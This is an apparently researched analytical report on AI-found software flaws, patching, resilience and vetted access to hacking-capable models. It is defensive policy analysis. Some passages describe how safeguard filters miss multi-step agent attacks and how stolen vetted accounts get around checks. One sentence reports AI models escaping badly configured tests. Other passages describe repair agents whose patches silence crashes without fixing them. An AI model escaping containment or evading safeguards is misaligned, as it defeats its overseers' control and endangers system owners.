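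GreyNoise saw its first success on day 7. If half the remaining systems installed the patch every 30 days, 85% would still have been exposed by then. If half installed it every 3 days, 20% would have been. The true share could be inside or outside that range. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that much of the internet was still vulnerable, which suggests that smaller operators patched slowly, but the large hosts that patched in advance would lower the total share exposed. To test the model properly, researchers would need daily scans of which servers had installed the patch, separated by size and type of owner, and the date when each group of attackers first had a reliable exploit.

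The PHP2Shell emergency was a qualified success for defenders, helped by luck, because a flaw that was easier to exploit would have given them much less time. CrowdSec compares PHP2Shell with React2Shell, an earlier flaw in common web software. The number of addresses attacking React2Shell grew 27-fold between the second and sixth days. For PHP2Shell, the number of new attacking addresses fell from 612 on the first full day to about 130 a day and stayed there.

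AI may itself have caused the emergency. Without it, the flaws might have stayed unusable for years, and no bank would have gone offline in October. But attackers were getting better models too. If they would have found a way to exploit the flaws within a year or so, finding it first was worth a few hours offline. If nobody else would have found it, the search created a new danger.

### What Google's counts prove

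Google has published broader evidence than a single emergency can provide. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

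These totals include zero-days and flaws that already had patches. Google attributes the increase mostly to attackers exploiting dangerous known flaws faster, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". In one case, a defenders' AI research agent found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust before attackers did. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure in February, and five more were within seven. Some customers were attacked before they had the patch.

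The counts are good evidence that exploitation grew, but weaker evidence that AI caused the growth. Google says only that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to discover zero-days. Attackers also had far more disclosed flaws to choose from, and investigators may have become better at noticing attacks. A few companies, including Oracle, accounted for many of the new disclosures, so part of the doubling may reflect what those companies chose to search and publish.

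A count of flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because one flaw in PHP can matter more than a hundred in obscure programs. Google's analysis found that the vulnerabilities AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely (reported by Kovacs (2026) in *Google*). AI may be better at finding this kind of flaw, or researchers may be pointing their agents at the most exposed software. Comparing AI and human searches of the same programs would help distinguish these explanations.

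### Maintained software and software nobody maintains

Optimists expect defenders to eventually find nearly every flaw worth finding. With help from AI, Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in two versions of its Chrome browser released in June 2026, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 versions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). Chrome normally updates itself, so the fixes reach most users quickly. OpenAI spent $1.2 million running its agents on the core of the Linux operating system, where they confirmed 948 flaws and wrote patches for them, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. That is less than $1,300 per flaw, not counting the human work of checking and installing the patches.

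Neither figure shows that flaws are running out. OpenAI also found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so next year's model may find many that this year's missed. The best sign that defenders are winning would be a repeat search of the same program, with a better model and a bigger budget, that finds very little. Until then, large numbers of repairs are consistent with either phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument.

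The pessimistic view concerns devices and software that don't update themselves. Sanabria points out that PHP runs inside twelve-year-old home routers, storage devices and company equipment, and many servers use outdated versions of the language. PHP released its fixes for four recent versions, but a router whose maker has stopped supporting it may never get them. Even for current software, the number of people available to fix bugs is growing slowly. The PHP Foundation told Reuters that bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same.

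Systems that never install a patch change the patching model's long-term results considerably. If the number of exposed systems halves every 30 days, only 0.02% remain exposed after a year. But if 10% never install the patch, about 10% remain exposed after one year and after five, even if the rest are patched faster.

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks attackers have an advantage because AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but has not sped up defence in the same way. He also thinks this could be temporary if AI learns to install patches without interrupting a service (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). That would help where someone still writes patches and the owner allows automatic changes. Owners of equipment that no longer gets patches would have to replace it, disconnect it or put a filter in front of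 it. Sanabria considers old devices low risk as long as they aren't exposed to untrusted networks, so even unpatched machines can be defended.

Both views are probably right about different systems. Browsers, large cloud services and well-funded open-source projects could become much harder to attack within a few years, while small hospitals, local water companies and home routers fall further behind. Total harm might not fall much then, because attackers would turn to the systems that were still easy to attack. Another hour of defensive work, or another dollar spent on replacing old equipment, would probably prevent the most damage if it went to those systems.

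## What research would make computer systems harder to attack and quicker to recover?

By late 2026, AI was finding software flaws much faster than people could repair them, so research that only finds more flaws is less useful than it was two years earlier. The harder problems are writing correct repairs, installing them on machines that can't be shut down, and keeping a hospital or water company running after an attack succeeds. Researchers are also trying to prevent flaws from getting into software.

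### AI that finds and repairs flaws

The largest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

Each system used a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Most also had language models read the code and write inputs that a fuzzer was unlikely to produce by chance. Once a system could trigger a crash, a model looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, retried the same input and, in most cases, ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model tried again.

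Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Patches in the final took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams patched 12 of them, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

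The final scores depended partly on which systems kept running. One program, Wireshark, took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, and probably brought down the systems that finished second and third. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied fairly ordinary techniques would have reached the top three.

Patches that looked right but weren't are a bigger concern. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose repair agents and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. Some patches suppressed the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. A wrong patch can be worse than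 none if it leads maintainers to close the report.

Those results come from 2025 models. Newer models are more capable, but the problem was still current in October 2026, when Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviewed a co-author of another study of AI-written patches. One promising check is to attack the repaired program again. The only team in DARPA's final whose submitted patches were all correct had run a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes, although strict filtering and the particular flaws it repaired may also explain its record. Researchers could test the value of this check directly by running several checking methods on the same patches and counting how many bad ones each method catches.

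The competition systems were also hard to use afterwards. All seven teams published their code, but it depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a framework that lets other people run and improve such systems on their own computers. They moved the winning system to it and found only 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them of high severity.

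### Thousands of reports and a few hundred fixes

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. The count as of 2 November 2026 is below.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
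| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic says human review limits the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Maintainers then have to understand each report, write or check a fix, and release it. They had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, though many reports were only weeks old.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The company, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger and compares that number with all 37,966 findings. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, since nobody had told them about most of the findings. Its evidence on unreviewed reports is more persuasive. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 such reports did not describe vulnerabilities and rated six as minor. The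 other nine were still unanswered.

VulnCheck also treats more than 1,600 duplicate findings as a failure. If other defenders found the same flaws independently, the duplicates are partly good news, because such overlap helps defenders in the long run.

GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot to send maintainers fewer, better reports, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Future efforts of this kind should measure how many correct fixes they get released per hour of a maintainer's time, because counting findings rewards them for adding to maintainers' backlog.

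### AI that writes secure code

Avoiding a security flaw takes less work than patching it on a million machines. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested an early version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on 89 programming tasks that invite security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. The figure is far too old to describe current models, but one cause of the problem remains. Developers train models on human-written code that contains mistakes, and then largely on whether the models' programs work, even though a working program can still let an attacker in.

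Developers could train coding models to write secure programs. During training, a second model would attack each program, and the coding model would be rewarded only if the program worked and the attack failed. A coding agent can also run security scanners before it hands over its work, or build on components that are safe by default and take deliberate effort to use dangerously.

Success is harder to measure here than in DARPA's competition, where the organisers knew which flaws they had planted. If an attacking model finds nothing, the program may be secure or the attacker may be weak. The coding model might also learn to defeat only that attacker.

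Lower error rates may not be enough either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-written code could spread vulnerable software widely. If AI halves the number of flaws per thousand lines but lets people produce five times as much code, the total number of flaws will be two and a half times as high. Researchers should also count flaws per finished product and check whether agents write more code than a task needs.

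### Proofs about programs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. A test tries some inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Suppose a bank's program moves an amount m from an account holding a to one holding b. The bank wants to be sure that a transfer never creates or destroys money, and never overdraws the first account:

for all a, b and m with 0 ≤ m ≤ a and b ≥ 0: (a − m) + (b + m) = a + b, and a − m ≥ 0

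The proof takes one line of algebra, but it assumes whole numbers with no size limit. If the program stores each balance in cents as a signed 32-bit number, no balance can exceed $21,474,836.47, and a deposit that crosses the limit may make the balance negative. The programmers have to include that limit in the property to rule out the error. The proof also doesn't cover who ordered the transfer, so a thief with a stolen password can empty the account without making the program violate the property.

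The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that its 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions, work correctly.

AI systems now write long, computer-checked proofs in mathematics, so the labour of proving software correct should become much less of an obstacle. Someone still has to specify what to prove, and a computer can't check that the specification includes everything the owner cares about. Programmers also change most software constantly, and each change may require a new proof.

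Verification therefore suits small, stable code that many other programs rely on. One of the flaws Anthropic reported in the encryption library wolfSSL let attackers forge the certificates computers use to confirm each other's identity. Trying to prove that the library rejects every invalid certificate would have exposed the mistake, if someone had defined "invalid" correctly.

### Translating old code

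Many flaws come from errors in handling memory. A program may write past the end of the space it has reserved, or keep using space it has already released. In older languages such as C, programmers must avoid these errors themselves. Rust, a newer language, rejects much of the code that would cause them before it runs, and stops the program if it accesses memory outside the space it reserved. About two thirds of the public vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard involve these errors. The share is probably lower in software as a whole, since many of the programs on the dashboard are written in C.

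Translating a program into Rust can remove such errors without anyone finding each one. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, and TNW (2026) lists designs that prevent whole classes of attack as one of the three uses for the credits.

Translating a large program into another programming language used to be too expensive for most projects, but two translations in 2026 were surprisingly cheap. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The lead engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once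 have taken a whole team a year or two.

That is roughly 15 cents per line, not counting salaries. At the same rate, translating Wireshark's 4.9 million lines would cost about $735,000. This is only a rough estimate, because Wireshark reads thousands of data formats and a translation could go wrong in any of them.

The work needed to check a translation is now the bigger uncertainty. The new version has to reproduce what the old one did, including undocumented quirks that customers rely on. Bun and Copilot had active developers who could notice and correct mistakes, but the software controlling a water pump may have no test suite, and its author may have retired. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its protections in marked sections, and a hurried translation may contain many such sections. Rust does not prevent logic errors either, such as wolfSSL's acceptance of forged certificates.

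Researchers could usefully translate several old programs from hospitals or factories, then run the old and new versions side by side on real data for months. They should count differences in behaviour, remaining flaws and hours of human checking. This would help show whether neglected software can now be replaced with little effort. The 2026 rewrites show only that new code can be produced that way.

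### From a finished fix to a protected machine

A fix protects people only once it reaches the version they use. Programmers often repair the newest code first and then have to copy the repair into older releases. Sometimes they forget, so the fix is public but users of the older release have nothing to install. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to spot, as Bressers (2026) notes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn even small public clues into working exploits, so keeping a flaw quiet until the patch is ready protects users less than it did. He concludes that projects need to patch and release faster (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

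Installing patches is harder still. A hospital can't restart a scanner during an examination, and a water company can't stop its pumps to test a patch. The maker of a machine may also have to approve the patch first. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Claude Mythos found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), but a clinic with one part-time technician can't hire on that scale.

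Waiting to test a patch can be sensible. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of stopping a hospital's booking system, an outage that would cost $200,000, and a week of tests lowers the chance to 1%. The tests save $8,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of one during that week is below 0.16%, which it probably is in most weeks. Once attackers have a reliable exploit, the hospital should install the patch immediately or put a filter in front of the system while it tests.

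Predicting which flaws attackers will use is therefore valuable. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 and 1,363 known to have been exploited, or about 1 in 73, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Google's narrower count of exploited vulnerabilities was 141 through August. A system owner who could identify in advance which flaws would be exploited would need far fewer emergency patches, though attackers would adapt if everyone ignored the same flaws.

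A public laboratory with copies of common pumps, scanners and controllers could test each patch once for hundreds of small organisations. For machines that must run all the time, engineers could install a second controller that takes over while they patch the first. Neither idea needs a scientific breakthrough, but somebody has to pay for the equipment and find out how well the laboratory's tests predict failures in real hospitals and waterworks.

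### Patches and outages in November 2026

Hurried patching may already be causing outages. In November 2026 a series of outages hit American banks, air travel and office software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said patching was at times causing short-term disruption, and security specialists thought it was probably a major factor in the outages, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times.

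Security patches plausibly caused some of the outages, but nobody has published enough to say how many. The nationwide halt to flights on 13 November followed the replacement of copper wires with fibre-optic cables, which flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, said nobody had fully explained the outages.

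Organisations could help by reporting what change preceded each outage, whether that change was a security patch, and which tests they had skipped. Without those records, system owners have no good estimate of how often patches fail, and can't tell whether an extra day of testing is worth the risk of delaying a patch.

### Cutting off an intruder automatically

Automatic containment software monitors a network for suspicious behaviour, such as one account trying to log in to hundreds of machines, and blocks the account or disconnects a computer without waiting for a person to act. This matters more now that AI agents can get deep into a network in minutes. Containment limits what an intruder can reach overnight, before the security team arrives to investigate.

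False alarms limit how widely organisations can use automatic disconnection. If a company has 10,000 computers and its software wrongly disconnects each one only once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the company will lose an average of one computer a day by mistake. Losing an office laptop is tolerable, but losing a computer that monitors a patient or controls a chemical process could be dangerous. Attackers might also cause false alarms on purpose. A gang that can't get into a hospital's records might imitate a break-in so that the hospital's own defences shut down its systems.

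Security software can also cause widespread failures without an attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's protection software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and paused when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. A pause of an hour or two usually reduces protection only slightly, although it could matter when an attack is already spreading.

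The software could also contain an attack in stages. It could first block an account's access to new machines, then cut the computer's connection to the internet, and disconnect it completely only if the suspicious activity continues. Owners would list the machines for which a person must approve each step. Researchers could test which responses are worth automating by running them on cyber ranges with simulated patients, pumps or customers, and measuring both the damage they prevent and the service they interrupt. Current tests of hacking ability mostly don't measure interruptions to service.

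### Keeping services running after a successful attack

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added societal resilience as a fourth area of AI safety research because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm wasn't enough. The 2025 edition had covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The contributors estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can't withdraw it or see who is using it, so hospitals and power companies have to prepare for attackers who have it.

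Unlike most defences, the ability to recover quickly helps even against attacks that nobody predicted. If a company suffers one serious attack every five years and takes ten days to recover, it loses two days a year on average. If AI doubles the number of attacks but better preparation cuts recovery to three days, the company loses only 1.2 days a year. Yet the agenda's list of resilience goals covers institutions' ability to recover from disruption in a single line, which gives researchers little guidance on how to improve it.

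Backups have to be separate from the systems they protect. According to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), Maersk had about 150 servers that stored its users' identities and access rights. The servers copied one another, but nobody had kept an independent backup. The NotPetya attack wiped every server it could reach. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it, and Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy. An attacker who spends weeks inside a network may also corrupt the backups, so an organisation needs older copies that nobody can change, and has to check that they work.

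Manual operation keeps a service going while technicians restore the computers. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers went to the substations and operated the equipment by hand, and power returned within hours, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A company that gives up both to save money may not notice until the next attack that it can no longer run its equipment by hand.

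Separating networks limits how much an organisation has to recover after an attack. If a water utility's email computers can't reach the ones that control its pumps, an attacker can't use a stolen office password to shut off the water. Keeping the networks apart is difficult because suppliers want remote access for maintenance, managers want live figures on their laptops, and each exception gives an attacker another route. AI agents could regularly search for forgotten connections, but their reports would need protection because they would be just as useful to an intruder.

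Rehearsals show whether recovery plans work. A hospital could switch off its record system for a few hours, continue on paper, and restore the data from a backup onto clean machines. Researchers could ask similar hospitals to follow different recovery plans and compare how long each took to resume treatment, how much data was missing and how many mistakes staff made. A small water company could start with a simpler test, such as running one pumping station by hand for a day without the usual operator. If nobody else knows how to run it, the company needs to train more staff, because a software patch can't fix that weakness.

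## Who should be able to use AI that can hack?

Anthropic and OpenAI let vetted security workers use hacking abilities that the companies block for everyone else. This gives defenders a head start that lasts until someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards, which may take less than a year. Restricting access for those few months seems worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair software, but it is hard to justify if they mostly add to a backlog of unrepaired flaws.

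Developers can't easily give a model the skills to defend software without also giving it the skills to attack it. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. Defenders often need the exploit too, to confirm that the flaw is real and that the patch works. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws. OpenAI's agents apparently wrote patches for the same 948 flaws, so each patch came with an exploit that could be used in an attack.

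### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which suggests that other developers will build models with the same ability even if they don't aim to.

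In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*.

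By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Repairs lagged far behind discoveries in the open-source projects that Anthropic searched itself, though the partners may have fixed their own products faster.

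### A general release with hacking blocked

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released one, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards it described as "robust enough for a general release", as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports. Fable 5 blocks security work that could serve either attack or defence, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile. In June Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and blocking this work largely avoids the need for precision.

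Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of misuse. If they flag a request, a weaker model answers it, and Anthropic tells the user. Vetted customers could use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.

The safeguards activate in less than 5% of sessions, including those about biology and chemistry. That figure doesn't show how many attackers they miss or how many defenders they obstruct. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers flag 99% of malicious sessions and 4% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, they would flag 99 malicious ones and almost 40,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 flagged session in 400 would be malicious, so passing flagged requests to a weaker model makes more sense than closing the accounts.

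On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). American security teams lost access too. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, with the government's approval.

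### What Anthropic checks

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
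| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main checks | Identity, purpose, account security | Also evidence of past security work, background checks on staff, and company-controlled devices | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

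Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. All three levels prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Anthropic normally keeps records of what users do to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt.

Anthropic gives vetted users a strong model, which *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying system as the public Fable 5.2. This means that only the safeguards differ between the model a penetration tester can use and the one available to the public.

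### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI also began with three levels of access, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The public got a model with ordinary safeguards, verified defenders got one that refused less, and a smaller group could test a version trained to be more permissive. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still ran into frequent refusals from the leading models.

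In August, OpenAI reorganised vetted access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the filters around a general model, and Red provides models trained for security work. OpenAI checks users' identity and account security, monitors their use, and requires a legal statement about its purpose. Since September, individual users have needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

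OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of the access levels on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The general model completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary filters and 2.0% with Blue access. Removing the filters made little difference because the model itself still refused. The specialised model, available only through Red access, completed 95.0%.

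GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, went first to a small number of approved customers (Shao 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI says it found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. In a separate programme for 65 open-source projects, OpenAI and its partners reported 1,885 findings and 661 patches (OpenAI's *Daybreak*). Maintainers accepted 458 of the patches, so about a quarter of the findings led to an accepted patch.

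These figures measure the benefit of vetted access. To judge the risk, outsiders would also need to know how often thieves took over approved accounts and how often approved users misused their access.

### Where vetting fails

A developer checks a customer when the account opens, but someone else may use the account later. The people behind exploit_agent, the automated attack system that Google described in November, had paid for or stolen access to commercial models. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their access keys at least every seven days. A key replaced every seven days and stolen at a random time would work for another three and a half days on average, whereas some attackers with ARTEX gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. Anthropic plans to stop allowing these keys for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. That should reduce theft, though it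 won't stop an approved user from selling access.

Filters also struggle with long tasks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters look for harmful intent in single requests or answers, while an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. An authorised penetration tester takes many of the same steps. The difference between the tester and a criminal is the system owner's permission, which a model can't detect from the code.

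Vetting and filters don't constrain an attacker who runs an open-weight model, and some attackers already run models on their own computers. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between July 2026 and April 2027. These dates are rough because the estimate comes from common benchmarks, and the gap in hacking ability may differ from the average.

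Competing companies can also shorten the head start. About two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well on several hacking tests. OpenAI's safeguards still blocked much of that ability for ordinary users, so the release didn't end the head start. But one company's restraint does little to preserve the head start if another releases a similar model with weak safeguards.

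### Research on identity and coordinated misuse

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares vetting with the checks that banks must make on their customers. American law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, and deliberate ignorance was no defence. Banks also learn how each customer normally uses an account, so they can notice when that changes. AI developers could study whether the same approach detects stolen accounts, and how many honest customers it would interrupt.

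Developers could test the first check by hiring investigators to apply under false identities and counting how many are approved. They should also count genuine applicants who fail because their country has no business register that Anthropic or OpenAI can search. Otherwise, a check that stopped every impostor by rejecting everyone from a country such as Malawi would look successful.

Proof that a tester has permission may be more useful than further proof of who the tester is. The owner of a network could sign a statement naming the systems a tester may attack and the dates of the test. The AI provider would check the statement before its model sent anything to those systems. This would let a little-known tester do legitimate work and would limit what a thief could do with a respectable company's account. Researchers would need to work out how to verify ownership when a company rents its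 computers from a cloud provider.

Bengio and colleagues also want better ways to monitor groups of AI agents, so that providers can detect and shut down coordinated misuse. A provider might compare the targets, timing and payment details of many accounts instead of judging each one alone. But a penetration-testing company with 75 approved users looks a lot like a coordinated campaign. To measure the trade-off, researchers could add simulated campaigns to records of ordinary use, then report how soon the monitoring found them and how many legitimate teams it wrongly flagged.

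One provider's monitoring would still miss part of a campaign that used several providers, as Vapor Panda's apparently did. Providers could share signs of misuse without sharing customers' conversations, but they would need rules about what to share and a way for wrongly accused customers to appeal.

### Research on open-weight models

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, so testing only the version its developer releases may understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues recommend deliberately retraining the model for harm, known as malicious fine-tuning, and testing the result before release. If the retrained version hacks much better than the original, the developer can still keep the weights private, which it can't do after releasing them.

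The result depends on how hard the testers try. A test with $1,000 of computing simulates an amateur on RAND's scale of attackers, while a well-known criminal gang might spend up to $1 million. Testers should therefore report the model's ability at several budgets. They should repeat the test later because retraining methods improve. They also need secure computers, since a successful test produces the model they are worried about.

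Another option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider careful filtering currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that filtering would work for cybersecurity, because a model can work out an attack from general reasoning and programming skill without memorising any exploits. An agent can also look up material that was filtered out.

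Sceptics of filtering training data are probably right about hacking. Filtering seems more promising for biological weapons, where specialised knowledge matters more. But even a filter that can be undone could be useful if undoing it is expensive. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same data, with hacking material removed for only one, and then retraining both to hack with equal budgets. If restoring the ability costs $500,000 with the filter and $500 without it, filtering would stop amateurs but not states. Researchers should also check how much ordinary programming skill the filtered model lost.

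### The case for teaching AI to attack

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build offensive agents themselves. For years, skilled hackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable or widely used systems, which protected small and unusual ones. Agents weaken that protection because attackers who use them can fail often and still make money. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that cost per attempt, an attacker who gains $50,000 from each success breaks even if about 1 attempt in 300 works.

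They make three proposals:

- tests that cover every stage of an attack
- agents trained to find flaws in real software, in place of agents that follow a fixed workflow
- rules that confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges, where what they learn can help train agents that only defend

The argument for the tests is strong because criminals will use open-weight models whether or not defenders are ready, and defenders who have never faced a capable agent have to guess what one would do. OpenAI has already gone further than the second proposal by training models for exploit development and letting approved customers use them outside research ranges.

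The main objection is that hacking tools and AI agents can escape their owners' control. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, and attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release. AI models got out of badly configured tests several times in 2026. Rules that confine an agent to an audited range don't work if the range is insecure. An agent that learned from attacks also probably could not remain purely defensive, because offensive and defensive work are so similar.

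Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, compare research on AI agents that can hack with dangerous biological research. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, but copying an AI agent costs very little, so a leaked agent could spread much further. They suggest that review boards assess the risk before researchers publish. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own should stay in an isolated environment.

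Researchers need a stronger justification for training agents specifically to attack than for testing general ones, and the evidence that such training teaches defenders much is mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model it came from on one exploit test. The general model did better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit on steps, and at finding flaws and reporting them well. If defenders can already learn what to expect from a general model, a specialised one adds the risk of a leak and teaches them little more. Researchers who want to build one should first name a defensive question that they can't answer with existing models.

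### Small defenders and poorer countries

Restricting access also harms the defenders who are left out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. O'Shei worries about independent open-source maintainers, who lack corporate security budgets even though large companies use their code.

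Both companies have since tried to widen access. Individual maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised use over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers. The highest levels of access remain hard to get. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. The US government takes part in reviewing applications for Specialized Access, which could be an obstacle for a power company in a country with poor relations with the United States.

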